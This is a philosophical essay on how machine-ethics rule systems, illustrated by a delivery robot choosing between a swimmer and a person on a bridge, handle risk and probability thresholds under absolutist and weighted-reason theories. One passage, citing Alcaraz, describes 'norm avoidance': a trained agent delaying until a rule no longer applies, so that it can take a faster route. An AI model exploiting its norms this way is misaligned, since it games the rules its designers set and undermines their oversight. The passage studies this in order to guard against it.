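The best defence is that default rules are meant to have exceptions. After one bad case, or preferably before it, the moral judge could add a rule against actions that would kill many people and rank it above the rescue rule. The robot would still follow a strict ranking of rules, but the ranking would no longer lead it into the crowd. This works for disasters that someone has thought of and that are certain to follow from the action.

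The new rule has the same difficulty as the others when a disaster is possible but not certain. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that the robot's weight will collapse a crowded bridge. If the rule covers every possible disaster, the robot lets the swimmer drown rather than take that chance. If it covers only disasters that are certain to happen, the robot drives on even when the chance of a collapse is 99 per cent.

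Using probabilities removes this difficulty but can create another. A one-in-a-billion chance of killing ten billion people amounts to ten expected deaths, so a machine that minimised expected deaths would accept nine certain deaths to avoid that chance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that expected utility theory may give implausible weight to tiny chances of enormous outcomes. Jill's case therefore supports using probabilities, but it does not show that a machine should always multiply them by the stakes and add up the results.

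## Strict moral priorities when no outcome is certain

The rule "never kill an innocent person" forbids an act that is certain to kill one, but it does not settle whether an act that might kill one is allowed. Philosophers call a moral theory absolutist if it prohibits some kinds of act however much good they would do. A reason-based agent with a strict priority between duties is similar, because no gain to the lower duty can outweigh the higher one. Both need a further rule for acts that have only some chance of violating the higher duty.

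### Two ways to ignore the probability

One option is to forbid every act that has any chance of violating a duty, a rule Lee-Stronach calls Positive Probability in *Morality, Uncertainty*. But nearly every act has some chance of violating nearly any duty. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, points out that anything a person does might break a promise they have forgotten making. Someone with an absolute duty to keep promises could therefore do nothing. Likewise, a robot that put the no-push rule above everything else could not cross even an empty bridge, because its camera might have missed somebody.

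If the robot ranks rescue first, the same rule would make it search the river day and night and never deliver a package, because there is always some chance that a person is drowning out of sight. Huemer describes a similar effect in charity. Some philosophers hold that one artistic masterpiece is worth more than any amount of help for people whose lives are barely worth living. If any chance of a masterpiece took the same priority, donors would have to give everything to art schools.

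The opposite option is to forbid only acts that are certain to violate the duty, but this forbids almost nothing because hardly any outcome is certain. If the delivery was important enough, a robot following this rule would be allowed to drive into someone even with a 99 per cent chance of pushing them off.

Some absolutists hope to avoid both extremes by forbidding only intentional harm to the innocent, since people can perhaps be sure of their own intentions. Huemer replies that they still cannot be sure who is innocent. If a man might be a murderer, anyone considering harming him intentionally has to decide how likely his innocence must be before the ban applies.

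### A threshold and two skiers

The natural compromise is to set a threshold for the probability of a violation. An act above the threshold is wrong whatever good it would do, while a large enough benefit can justify an act below it.

Smith and Jackson raised the best-known objection to this answer in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006). Tarsney restates their example in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*. Two skiers are heading down a mountain on different paths. Each will set off an avalanche that kills ten people, and a marksman can stop each avalanche only by shooting the skier. The marksman believes it is right to kill a deliberate attacker in defence of others, but absolutely wrong to kill someone who threatens others by accident. Each skier is probably an attacker but may just be careless, and the two probabilities are independent.

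Suppose the threshold is 5 per cent and each skier has a 4 per cent chance of being innocent. The marksman is allowed to shoot each skier when the two shots are considered separately. But the chance that at least one skier is innocent is 1 − 0.96 × 0.96 = 0.0784, or 7.84 per cent, so the marksman is not allowed to shoot both.

In another variant, the marksman can hit both skiers with one bullet. That looks like a single act with a 7.84 per cent risk, so the threshold rule forbids it. Yet the rule permits two separate shots that would kill and save the same people, with the same chance of a mistake.

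Tarsney also mentions a simpler complaint, close to Dargasz's worry about moral robustness, that any particular threshold seems arbitrary.

### Huemer's general argument

Huemer extends the objection to every theory with lexical priority, in which one kind of reason outweighs any amount of another. He relies on the principle that if it is right to do A whether or not you do B, and right to do B whether or not you do A, then it is right to do both. He calls this principle "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong".

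The words "whether or not" are essential because they rule out an apparent counterexample. A bomb-disposal officer might be able to defuse a bomb by cutting either the red wire or the blue one, but would set it off by cutting both. Cutting the red wire is therefore right only if the officer does not also cut the blue one. The skiers' case is different because shooting one skier does not affect the danger from the other, or the chance that the other is innocent.

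Strict duties to act can also conflict with the principle that two wrongs don't make a right. Suppose the robot puts rescue above deliveries whenever it has more than a 5 per cent chance of saving someone. It could search two stretches of river, each with an independent 4 per cent chance of saving a swimmer. Neither search alone passes the threshold, so delivering enough packages takes precedence over either one. Together the searches have a 7.84 per cent chance of saving someone, so no number of deliveries can outweigh them. The robot should therefore do both searches, even though each is wrong when judged separately.

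Huemer's own solution gives up strict priority. If a violation that is certain counts against an act with weight W, a violation with probability p counts with weight p × W. Suppose that killing an innocent skier is as bad as letting 200 people die. Each shot then counts as the equivalent of 8 deaths and saves 10 people, while both shots together count as 16 deaths and save 20. The verdicts agree because the harm and the benefit both double. However, the marksman could then also kill someone known to be innocent in order to save 201 others, which an absolutist refuses to accept.

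### Limits on total risk

An absolutist can instead apply the threshold to everything the agent does over a plan or a lifetime. After shooting one skier, the marksman has used up most of the permitted 5 per cent risk and must spare the other. This removes the inconsistency and explains why shooting both skiers with one bullet is no worse than shooting them with two. A less attractive result is that the ten people threatened by the second skier die because of the order in which the skiers came.

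Huemer objects that such a limit would rule out almost any system of criminal justice. Suppose courts convict only when the chance of innocence is at most one in 20,000, a thousand times stricter than the 5 per cent threshold. If every convicted defendant had exactly that chance of being innocent, the risk of at least one wrongful conviction would pass 5 per cent after 1,026 convictions. After a million, the courts would have punished about 50 innocent people.

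It is also unclear whose risks to add together. If all juries share one limit, the standard of proof has to rise with every conviction in the country. If each jury has its own limit, a new jury might convict at 95 per cent certainty, while one that had already convicted a doubtful defendant would need 99 per cent. Both results seem absurd, since a defendant's fate should not depend on other people's trials.

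Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch propose limiting the risk to each potential victim instead. *Action, Deontology, and Risk* (Tenenbaum 2017) explains that, on their view, rights belong to individuals, and no combined person, "the first skier or the second", could complain about the total risk. Since each skier faces only a 4 per cent chance of being killed while innocent, the marksman may shoot both, with one bullet or two. Their limit also permits courts to operate, because each defendant faces only a small risk of wrongful punishment.

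This proposal handles the skiers well, but the original problem returns when the same person faces several risks. If two acts each expose the same pedestrian to a 4 per cent risk, the proposal permits either act alone but forbids doing both.

A more serious problem is that the rule allows certain harm to many people as long as nobody can tell who they will be. In Huemer's example, a soldier can end a war either by shooting one man, who has a 10.1 per cent chance of being an innocent civilian, or by having a computer fire a missile at one of ten cities chosen at random, killing a million innocent inhabitants. If the rule forbids exposing any innocent person to a risk above 10 per cent, the soldier must choose the missile. Tenenbaum imagines a driver whose car would release a virus that is almost certain to kill one unknown person. Each person's risk is about one in seven billion, but the driver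 surely may not make the trip to buy running shoes.

### Denying that permissions add up

Tarsney defends the threshold and rejects the demand that it apply to combinations. He first uses stochastic dominance to try to show that the threshold need not be arbitrary. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach each level of value, and more likely to reach some level. It is hard to see why anyone should choose a dominated option.

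In Tarsney's example, someone has tickets to a big game but may have promised to help a friend paint her house. Keeping a promise has the highest possible value and breaking one has the lowest. If no promise was made, going to the game is worth 20 and painting is worth 5. The table shows each option's probability of reaching each level of value when the chance that a promise was made is exactly one half.

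| Option | At least 5 | At least 20 | Highest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paint | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Go to the game | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Painting is at least as likely as the game to reach each level, so it dominates. If the chance of a promise falls to 0.49, the game has a 0.51 chance of reaching 20 and painting has only a 0.49 chance, so neither option dominates. The threshold of one half therefore follows from a general principle of choice.

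A threshold of one half is far too lenient for serious duties. Tarsney admits that a judge should not punish someone who has a 49 per cent chance of being innocent, and presents the threshold as a minimum that absolutists can make stricter.

The argument also assumes that fulfilling the duty is supremely good, which is odd for a duty not to harm. If standing still has only ordinary value for the robot, waiting dominates hurrying only when a push is certain, and the threshold disappears. Tarsney notes that the argument does not need this assumption for agents who are sufficiently uncertain about the value of all their options, and that the threshold can then be much lower.

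To deal with the skiers, Tarsney proposes a principle called Minimalism. It holds that moral permissions apply to single choices, and that a combination of choices has no moral status beyond what its parts give it. Absolutists already think this way to some extent. They say that you must not lie now even to prevent yourself from telling five equally bad lies later.

On this view, a marksman who shoots both skiers with one bullet still makes two choices, one about each skier, and carries them out with a single movement. But if the marksman can only shoot both skiers or neither, shooting is one choice with a 7.84 per cent risk, so it is forbidden. The marksman may therefore kill both with one bullet only if shooting them separately was also possible. Tarsney accepts this as a real drawback of the view.

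Minimalism avoids paralysis and contradictory permissions, but it does not account for how risks accumulate. Under minimalism, someone who fired a thousand shots, each with a 4 per cent chance of killing an innocent person, would kill about 40 people without doing anything wrong.

Tenenbaum also denies that a series of acts must be permissible if each act is, but draws the opposite conclusion about long series. In his example, an office worker brings a dog to work although one unknown colleague is allergic. The colleague would be in danger only if trapped with the dog in a broken lift. This is very unlikely, so bringing the dog is permissible. The worker then becomes the lift operator and rides up and down with the dog all day. Each ride is as safe as before, but the colleague could now rightly complain that an accident was bound to happen sooner or later. For Tenenbaum, adopting a policy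 of riding with the dog all day is a different act from taking a single ride, and it can be wrong even if every ride would be permissible by itself.

This seems right about the dog, and it doesn't require courts to shut down, since running a justice system is also a different act from convicting one defendant. Its weakness is that it doesn't specify exactly when harmless rides become a dangerous policy. Tenenbaum accepts this because he thinks moral rules apply to kinds of act with vague boundaries, such as killing, endangering and imposing a trivial risk. People can work with such categories, but a programmer has to specify where the boundary is.

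He also makes some permissions depend on knowledge rather than probability. Under one such rule, a soldier may shoot only if they know that the target is an attacker. What counts as knowledge can depend on the stakes. For example, a llama's owner may know that it does not spit, but no longer know this well enough after learning that its spit would leave a particular child in lifelong pain. A machine that followed this approach would need a stricter standard for knowledge as the possible harm grew.

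### Absolutist rules that use probabilities

Lee-Stronach tries to determine which absolutist theories can handle risk. An adequate theory should permit some risky acts and forbid others, and it should give the same verdict on the same conduct however someone describes it. When the only two available acts are equally good, it should permit the less wrongful one.

Lee-Stronach proves that a theory cannot meet these conditions if it judges each act only by that act's own risk. The skiers example shows one reason, and another is that such a theory gives no guidance when every option exceeds the risk threshold. If a robot with failing brakes must choose between a 6 per cent and a 60 per cent chance of a push, a 5 per cent threshold forbids both, although the first is obviously better.

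The theory therefore has to compare the available acts. Ordinary expected value does this, but if each benefit keeps its full value regardless of the others, enough small benefits will outweigh any wrong. Lee-Stronach describes two ways to prevent that.

The first is to rank acts by expected value on two levels. The agent chooses the act that best respects people and considers other benefits only to break ties. When applied to whole plans, this rule gives consistent verdicts and never trades a duty for a benefit. But exact ties are rare, so the other benefits would almost never count. If staying put were even slightly safer than crossing, the robot would never deliver a package across the bridge. Lee-Stronach proves that the rule permits some risky acts, but the proof assumes only that the best available act is sometimes risky, which is true whenever every option carries some risk. In practice,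 the rule is nearly as restrictive as forbidding any chance of a violation.

Ranking duties in levels is more useful when there are serious duties on both sides. If rescuing and not pushing both belong to the higher level, the robot can compare the danger to a swimmer with the danger to the person on the bridge, and consider packages only to break ties. But neither of those two duties then has strict priority over the other.

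The second method caps the value of benefits that compete with a duty. Each extra benefit adds less than the one before, and the total never reaches the value of the duty. Lee-Stronach defends this by arguing that the value of doing good can depend on not doing wrong. Happiness that a society gained by torturing a child, for instance, would have little or no moral value.

With a ceiling on the total value of benefits, moderate risks are permissible and no amount of benefit justifies a certain violation. But a series of individually permissible risks can be forbidden as a whole. Suppose a push has a disvalue of 1 and n deliveries are together worth 0.05 × n/(n + 1), which never reaches 0.05. If each crossing has a 0.1 per cent chance of a push, one delivery is worth 0.025 and has an expected disvalue of 0.001, so the robot may cross. Fifty deliveries are worth slightly less than their expected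 disvalue of 0.05, so a plan to make all fifty is forbidden. The designer has to decide whether the robot should judge each crossing separately or keep a running total.

### Lazar on duty under doubt

Lazar takes a less strict position in *Duty and Doubt*, weighting each reason by the probability that it applies. Huemer uses the same arithmetic, but Lazar uses it to defend deontology. A duty not to harm can weigh more than a duty to help, and an agent can have especially strong reasons not to commit a wrong personally, even if doing so would prevent others from committing more wrongs.

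In the earlier example where hurrying scored −0.30 and waiting −0.40, each death counted equally. If a death by pushing counts more than 1.5 times as much as a death by drowning, waiting is better.

Lazar also wants to preserve the common view that people need not always do what is best. One of his proposed rules permits an act if every better alternative would either require an unreasonable sacrifice from the agent or be better only for the agent. A robot presumably has no interests of its own, so this rule would require it to choose the best act on balance.

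Lazar has a separate argument against ignoring unlikely outcomes. Suppose a robot disregards any outcome with a probability below 1 per cent, and has a 3 per cent chance of pushing someone during a crossing. The designer could divide the push into four outcomes, according to which corner of the robot hits the person, each with a probability of 0.75 per cent. The robot would then ignore all four. A limit on the total chance of a push avoids this problem, because dividing the outcome doesn't change the total.

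Weighing reasons in proportion to probability avoids paralysis. It also ensures that independent choices that are each permissible are permissible together, at least when the agent chooses the better option each time. However, a large enough benefit can, in principle, outweigh a duty. Lazar tries to limit this problem in *Limited Aggregation and Risk*, starting from the view that we should save one person's life rather than spare any number of people a headache. The headaches don't count because each sufferer would have a duty to put up with one to save a life.

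Late packages presumably matter no more than headaches. But it is permissible to drive to a shop for popcorn, even though enough such trips will eventually kill someone. Lazar therefore asks whether absolutists who relax their view for small risks end up abandoning it in the long run. In *Duty and Doubt*, he says that moral philosophy still needs a theory of how to act rightly over a sequence of choices.

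### Ten thousand crossings

Suppose a delivery robot's no-push rule has priority over deliveries, and nobody is in the water. The robot makes 10,000 crossings, meets someone on the bridge each time and has an independent 0.1 per cent chance of pushing them off. It will push about ten people on average, and the chance that it pushes nobody is about one in 22,000.

| How the designer applies the no-push rule | What the robot does |
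|---|---|
| Forbid any chance of a push | Never crosses |
| Forbid only a certain push | Crosses every time |
| Allow up to 5 per cent per crossing | Crosses every time |
| Allow up to 5 per cent over the robot's lifetime | Stops after 51 crossings |
| Allow up to 5 per cent per person | Crosses every time if it always meets someone new, but stops after 51 crossings if it always meets the same commuter |
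| Minimise expected pushes, then maximise deliveries | Never crosses if staying put is safer |
| Count a push as equal to a fixed number of packages | Crosses every time if the number is below 1,000, and never if it is above |

All but the last of these rules keep some form of strict priority, yet the robot's conduct ranges from never moving to pushing ten people into the river. So the public can learn very little about how safe the robot is from the priority order alone.

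An operator could easily get around the lifetime limit, although it looks like the most responsible choice. If 200 robots each made 50 crossings, each robot's chance of pushing someone would stay below 5 per cent, but together they would still push about ten people. An operator might also claim that a robot with new software is a new agent with a fresh allowance. It makes more sense to apply the limit to the operator, who decides about all 10,000 crossings at once when putting the robots into service. Tenenbaum's point about policies fits this decision well. To keep the total chance of a push below 5 per cent, the operator would have to reduce the risk per crossing to about one in 195,000, for example by making the robots slower or giving them softer bumpers.

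A designer who never considers the question still ends up with one of these rules. Dargasz's shield, with its limit of 0.8, keeps no record of earlier steps. If three steps in a row each had an independent 0.5 chance of pushing someone off, the shield would allow all three, although the chance of at least one push would be 0.875. This is the kind of threshold rule that Smith and Jackson criticise, applied to each step separately.

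The same problem can affect the robot's labels. Suppose the cut-off for "a person is drowning" is 0.5, and the camera shows two swimmers who each have an independent 0.4 chance of drowning. If the program checks the swimmers one at a time, the label is false for both and the robot continues its delivery. If it checks whether anyone in the river is drowning, the probability is 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.64, so the label is true and the robot has a duty to attempt a rescue.

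## Admitting probabilities as premises of moral rules

If a robot's shield or labels contain a probability cut-off, that probability already affects what the robot owes people, but nobody can see this by reading its rules. Dargasz discusses several ways to bring expected results into the moral reasoning itself. A probability could help define what counts as a rescue or determine which rule ranks higher. Rewording a duty might also make the probability unnecessary.

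Suppose a robot is two steps from a swimmer and someone is blocking the bridge. If the robot waits one step for the bridge to clear, the rescue takes three steps. The swimmer then survives with probability (1 − p)³, where p is the chance of drowning at each step. That probability is 0.729 if p is 0.1 and 0.343 if p is 0.3.

### Counting a good enough rescue as a rescue

The original rescue rule requires a rescue as quickly as possible, so a robot that waits violates it. Dargasz considers relaxing this standard so that an action fulfills the duty if the expected result of taking it, and then following the rescue strategy, is above a threshold. Researchers who study human decisions call this satisficing, or accepting an option that meets some standard instead of looking for the best one.

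Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the rescue rule ranks above the no-push rule. If p is 0.1, waiting leaves a chance of 0.729, so it counts as a rescue. Waiting also pushes nobody, so the two duties share a first step, the program records no conflict, and the robot waits. If p is 0.3, waiting leaves a chance of only 0.343 and no longer counts as a rescue. The duties then conflict, and the robot hurries because the rescue rule ranks higher.

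The drawback of a hidden threshold is that it makes the record misleading. When p is 0.1, the record does not show that 0.729 was good enough, so Dargasz concludes that the ranking of the rules can no longer fully justify the robot's behaviour. The robot would also have to report what it counts as a rescue. That seems easy to add, so the misleading record is a reason to extend the explanation, not a decisive objection to the threshold.

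A relaxed standard can also excuse too much. Suppose the bridge is empty and p is 0.1. Going straight to the swimmer gives a 0.81 chance of survival, while delivering the package first adds four steps and lowers the chance to 0.9⁶, or about 0.53. Both are above 0.5, so both count as fulfilling the duty, and the robot may deliver the package first. To prevent this, the designer would have to allow a slower but good enough rescue only when a faster one would endanger somebody.

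### Letting the odds decide the order

The other approach leaves the duties as they are and lets expected results change their ranking. The robot's present logic fixes the ranking for all situations, but Horty also developed variable-priority default theories, in which the reasoner can draw conclusions about the ranking. Dargasz explains how they work:

- Every rule has a name, and a new symbol expresses that one named rule ranks above another. A statement about priority can therefore be the conclusion of a rule.
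- The background information W guarantees that no rule ranks above itself and that longer rankings stay coherent, as they do in the present design.
- The robot derives the ranking from the rules it accepts. One rule ranks above another if W and the conclusions of the accepted rules imply that it does.

Dargasz proposes two priority rules for the bridge. If some action that is safe for the person on the bridge still leaves a good enough prospect of rescue, the no-push rule ranks higher. If no safe action does, the rescue rule ranks higher. (The formulas printed in the thesis reverse this order, but the explanation beside them makes the intention clear.)

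With a threshold of 0.5, the robot again waits when p is 0.1 and hurries when p is 0.3. The verdict changes where (1 − p)³ = 0.5, which is at p = 1 − 0.5^(1/3), or about 0.206. Other thresholds move this point:

| Threshold for a good enough prospect | Verdict changes at p = | p = 0.10 | p = 0.11 | p = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.331 | Wait | Wait | Wait |
| 0.50 | 0.206 | Wait | Wait | Hurry |
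| 0.72 | 0.104 | Wait | Hurry | Hurry |
| 0.90 | 0.035 | Hurry | Hurry | Hurry |

A threshold of 0.72 produces the same switch between 0.10 and 0.11 that Dargasz criticises in reward-trained agents, so moving a threshold into a rule does not make behaviour change more smoothly. It does avoid the misleading record, because the robot can now report that there was a conflict, which rule took priority and why.

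A probability premise leaves a gap that the fulfilment threshold does not. The premise is met whenever a safe action with a good prospect of rescue exists, but nothing obliges the robot to take it. Once the no-push rule defeats the rescue rule, the duty to rescue is no longer binding, and in Dargasz's robot the delivery network is then in control. The shield would prevent a collision, but the network might turn away from the swimmer toward another bridge. A designer could close the gap by adding a duty to choose a safe action that keeps the prospect of rescue above the threshold.

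The premise also refers to an expected return, which differs from a probability because later rewards are discounted. With the rescue network's discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 at the third step counts as 0.81. If p is 0.1, the expected return from waiting is 0.81 × 0.729, or 0.59. With a threshold of 0.5, the verdict changes when p is about 0.149, instead of 0.206 without the discount. Even in a river where nobody drowns, a rescue at the eighth step would have a return of only 0.9⁷, or 0.48. The robot would then put rescue first and might push someone off the bridge to reach a swimmer who was certain to survive. The rule should refer to the undiscounted probability of rescuing the swimmer in time.

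### What a single threshold overlooks

Dargasz's premise depends only on the swimmer's chances after waiting, not on how much waiting has reduced them. If p is 0.9, hurrying barely helps the swimmer. But the swimmer's chance after waiting is far below 0.5, so the rescue rule still ranks higher and the robot endangers the person on the bridge.

Distance has a similar effect. When p is 0.1 and the rescue takes six steps after a wait, the swimmer's chance is 0.531 and the robot must wait. If the rescue takes seven steps, the chance is 0.478 and the robot must hurry. But waiting lowers the more distant swimmer's chance by slightly less, about 5.3 percentage points compared with 5.9.

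A better premise would be "waiting lowers the swimmer's chance of survival by more than 0.1". For a robot two steps away, the loss is p(1 − p)², so the robot would hurry only if p was between about 0.13 and 0.59. It would wait if the river was fairly safe or if the swimmer was almost certain to drown anyway.

This premise does not account for the probability of a push, except through the limit that defines a safe action. A designer could add a priority rule that ranks the rescue rule higher when a push is very unlikely, but this might contradict an existing priority rule. Variable-priority theories can handle such conflicts because they name priority rules too, which lets a further rule rank them. However, each priority rule that depends on a probability needs its own threshold, and the list of rules could soon become hard to follow.

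Most of the list could be replaced by one rule that ranks rescue higher if the chance of a push is smaller than the amount by which waiting reduces the swimmer's chance of survival. This condition is either true or false, so it can serve as a premise just as "a person is in the water" can. But it is also the expected-value rule for a robot that counts every push as a death. A logic of default rules can therefore reproduce almost any way of weighing probabilities if the arithmetic is built into its premises. The logic still makes the comparison readable and allows exceptions to be added, but it does not limit how far probabilities determine the robot's duties.

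Learning agents can also exploit exceptions to rules. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, describes agents with argument-based advisors that decide which norms apply in a given context. Alcaraz warns of norm avoidance, in which an agent exploits its norms much as it might exploit a badly designed reward. One form is to reach a state in which the norm no longer applies. On the bridge, if the swimmer is tiring, a robot could escape the no-push rule by delaying until waiting would leave the swimmer a chance below 0.5. A robot trained for fast deliveries might learn to do this if its shortest route led past the person on the bridge. The designer could remove the incentive by basing the priority on the swimmer's prospects when the robot first had a duty to help.

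### Rescuing people before they drown

Splitting the rescue duty into two rules seems to avoid numbers altogether. The new rule to rescue people before they drown ranks above the no-push rule, and the older rule to rescue them as quickly as possible ranks below it.

If a swimmer is certain to stay afloat for 15 steps, the robot can wait one step and still be certain to rescue them before they drown, as the new rule requires. Waiting breaks only the older rule, which requires the fastest possible rescue. The no-push rule defeats that older rule, so the robot waits. If the swimmer can last only two steps, waiting is fatal. The new rule then defeats the no-push rule, and the robot hurries. The record gives the correct reason for both decisions, and nobody had to choose a threshold.

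Dargasz keeps the older rule for two reasons. Under the new rule alone, the robot would have no reason to arrive before the last possible moment, although an earlier rescue is better. It would also have no duty toward someone who cannot climb out but is in no danger of drowning. Engineers make a related distinction between safety properties, such as "nobody ever drowns", and liveness properties, such as "everyone eventually gets out".

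When drowning is random, the new rule is unclear, because no action guarantees a rescue in time. The robot must always hurry if it has to give the swimmer the best possible chance, but it can always wait if any chance is enough. Between these extremes, someone has to decide how likely a timely rescue must be. With p at 0.1, hurrying gives the swimmer a chance of 0.81 and waiting gives 0.729. A standard of 0.7 allows both, and a standard of 0.8 allows only hurrying. A standard of 0.9 allows neither, so the robot cannot fulfil its highest duty. The rewording therefore avoids the fulfilment threshold, and the risk of a misleading record that comes with it, only when the results are certain.

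The proposed order is also open to a moral objection. "Nobody drowns" and "the robot pushes nobody off" both forbid an outcome, but the robot has to act to prevent a drowning, whereas it can avoid pushing people by holding back. Dargasz connects this difference with the doctrine of doing and allowing, which holds that causing harm is worse than allowing it. Philosophers disagree about the doctrine, but a judge who accepted it might rank the no-push rule first, and the robot would then wait even if the swimmer had only two steps left.

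### Who sets the threshold

The robot's thresholds include the number that defines a good enough rescue and the limit that defines a safe action. Dargasz calls them ethical hyperparameters, because they strongly affect how the robot treats people. Engineers use "hyperparameter" for a setting that they choose before training starts. In Dargasz's view, programmers should not choose these thresholds arbitrarily, and the moral judge should teach them to the robot case by case, as with the rules.

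Dargasz does not say how this feedback would work, but it could be simple. Suppose the judge accepts waiting when it leaves the swimmer a chance of 0.729, and objects when it leaves 0.343. The threshold then lies between these figures. A case halfway between them, at 0.536, would halve the range, and five such cases would narrow it to about 0.012. The robot would have to store the probabilities of each case along with the judge's reply, which the published procedure does not do.

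This works only if the judge's answers depend on the swimmer's chance alone. A judge might object to waiting when that chance is 0.6 because a push was very unlikely, and accept waiting when it is 0.4 because a small child was on the bridge. No single threshold fits both answers, and a program that settled on the average, 0.5, would get both cases wrong. It should ask the judge what else differed between the cases, since the contradiction suggests a premise is missing.

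The judge also has to know the odds, so its ignorance no longer protects the robot against overfitting. This loss matters less if the odds come from the real world instead of one simulator. Dargasz observes that in a real river, frantic movements may indicate that a swimmer has little time left, and calm behaviour may indicate the opposite.

Such signs could serve as premises themselves, for example in a rule that rescue ranks higher if the swimmer is struggling. A witness could check this premise more easily than a probability, and the judge could teach it without numbers. But the rule's reliability depends on how well struggling predicts drowning. If some people drown quietly, the robot will wait in cases where it should hurry. Someone would still have to collect statistics to find out how often this happens.

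### Reasons with numerical weights

Priority rules can reverse the order of two duties, but they cannot make a reason count slightly more when a probability rises slightly. According to Knoks and Slavkovik, philosophers almost universally agree that one reason can favour an action more strongly than another. Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit represent this strength with numbers in *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics*. They also criticise Horty's approach because there is no natural way to add up several reasons in a ranking. Jahn and colleagues mention this work as another way to formalise reasons, although their own system, GRACE, uses priorities.

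In the weighted model, the program adds up the weights of the reasons for each option, subtracts the weights of the reasons against it, and permits the option with the highest total, or all of them if several tie. Other facts can change a reason's weight. An amplifier increases it, an attenuator reduces it, and an undercutter sets it to zero. For example, a promise is a reason to do what you promised, but it loses all its weight if the other person releases you.

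The model has no dedicated component for probabilities. GenEth, an earlier system, learns ethical principles from experts' verdicts on dilemmas. Alcaraz and colleagues note that its designers briefly mention probability but suggest leaving it out of the representation. GenEth describes each action with whole numbers, usually from −2 to 2, that show how far the action satisfies or violates each duty. An expert who wanted to enter a small chance of serious harm would therefore have to decide whether to score it like a certain but minor harm.

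Probabilities could enter the weighted model as attenuators. In one of its formulas, an attenuator with weight a divides the weight of a reason by 1 + a. To multiply a reason's weight by the probability q of an outcome, a designer would set a to (1 − q)/q, which is 1 for an even chance and 9 for a chance of one in ten. Since each attenuator has a fixed weight, the designer would need several to cover the range of probabilities. The facts "the chance is below a half", "below a quarter" and "below an eighth" could each have a weight of 1. Each true fact would halve the reason's weight, so the weight would fall in steps as the chance fell.

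Multiplying each weight directly by the probability would be simpler. In the earlier example, hurrying saves the swimmer with probability 0.9 and pushes someone off with probability 0.2, while waiting saves the swimmer with probability 0.6. If saving the swimmer and not pushing anyone off both have a weight of 1, hurrying scores 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 and waiting scores 0.6, so the robot should hurry. If not pushing anyone off has a weight of 2, hurrying scores 0.5, so the robot should wait.

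These verdicts match those of an expected-value calculation that gives pushing the same extra weight. The weighted model still treats the two dangers separately, so the robot can report that the swimmer's better chances counted 0.3 in favour of hurrying and the danger of a push counted 0.4 against it. A designer could also add an undercutter. If the person on the bridge is wearing a safety line, for instance, this fact could cancel the reason against a collision. But the designer would have to be sure that the line always held, since an undercutter ignores any remaining risk.

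This approach is attractive mainly because a program can learn the weights from judged cases. Alcaraz and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, which starts with a set of candidate solutions, combines the better ones and makes random changes. They generated 500 artificial cases, trained the program on 200 and tested it on the other 300. The program identified the permissible options in about 90 per cent of the test cases when there were 50 relevant considerations, and in well above 80 per cent when there were 100.

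The program's average accuracy stayed above 90 per cent even when each training case had a 40 per cent chance of carrying a random verdict. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to learn from inconsistent human judges. However, much of the success came from information supplied in advance about which considerations counted for or against which options. Weighting every consideration equally was enough for 62 to 73 per cent accuracy, depending on the formula.

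The artificial verdicts came from the same kind of model that the program was meant to learn. The experiments therefore show that it can recover weights if moral judgements have this structure, but they do not show that human judgements do. Each consideration was either present or absent, so the program never had to learn how a probability should affect a weight. Streit's doctoral thesis develops the approach into a fuller framework for an artificial moral agent and tests it for accuracy and robustness.

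A single weight for each reason may be too crude. *Balancing for Agent Decision Making through Argumentation* (Yu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) formalises the philosopher Chris Tucker's theory, which gives every reason two weights. The justifying weight measures how much a reason helps make an action permissible, and the requiring weight measures how much it helps make the alternatives impermissible. In one example, you can save a child from a burning building and suffer severe burns, keep a promise to meet a friend at a café, or stand and watch. Saving the child has justifying and requiring weights of 100 each, and keeping the promise has 25 each. Avoiding the burns has a justifying weight of 500 but no requiring weight, because you may accept the burns if you wish.

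An option is permissible if its justifying weight is at least as great as the requiring weight of every alternative. Going to the café is permissible because 525 is more than 100. Saving the child is also permissible, but standing and watching is not, because it has no justifying weight to match the promise's requiring weight.

Yu and colleagues treat the burns as certain in this example. If the burns were only a risk and their weight were scaled by their probability, the case for going to the café would be 500 times that probability, plus 25. This falls below 100 when the probability is under 0.15, and saving the child then becomes the only permissible option. The 0.15 threshold follows from the weights, so nobody has to write it down. Dargasz objects to thresholds that arise in this way from a reward function. Here at least anyone who knows the weights can calculate the threshold, but the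 people who chose the weights may not have noticed it.

Weighting principles by probability is also hard to combine with strict priorities. The hospital robot that Baum and colleagues described in 2019 multiplies the probability that a principle applies by the principle's importance. They add that principles the robot must enforce without exception might need an infinite weight. But an infinite weight multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so such a principle would override everything else even if the chance that it applied were one in a million.

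## Machines that weigh probabilities directly

A designer can have the machine compare the possible results of each action directly, instead of writing probabilities into the premises of rules. In the earlier bridge example, where hurrying saves the swimmer nine times in ten and waiting six times in ten, a machine that minimises expected deaths hurries if the chance of a push is below 0.3. Other ways of weighing the same figures change that threshold, sometimes in directions few people would endorse.

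### Defending a choice afterwards

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed a procedure called hypothetical retrospection. Before acting, the decision maker imagines having reached each foreseeable outcome and asks whether the choice would still be defensible, given what they knew when they made it.

Kolker and colleagues illustrate this with an example of Hansson's, in which someone can take an apple or toss a coin for a free holiday in Hawaii. If they toss the coin and lose, they get nothing, but they can defend their choice by saying that an even chance of the holiday was worth more than an apple. If they take the apple, they have no such defence for passing up the holiday, so they should toss the coin. A choice is judged by whether the reasoning was sound, not by whether the person regrets it, since people often regret things they could not have foreseen.

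Hansson gave no exact steps for comparing outcomes, so in 2023 Kolker and colleagues supplied some. For every possible outcome of an action, their program constructs an argument that the action was acceptable even though it led there. An outcome of a rival action attacks this argument if the answer to two questions is yes:

1. Did this outcome violate a moral principle that the rival outcome did not?
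2. Was this action more likely than the rival action to violate that principle?

When the principle is to do as much good as possible, the questions are instead which outcome was better and which action had the higher expected value. An action's acceptability is the total probability of its unattacked outcomes, and the program picks the action with the highest acceptability.

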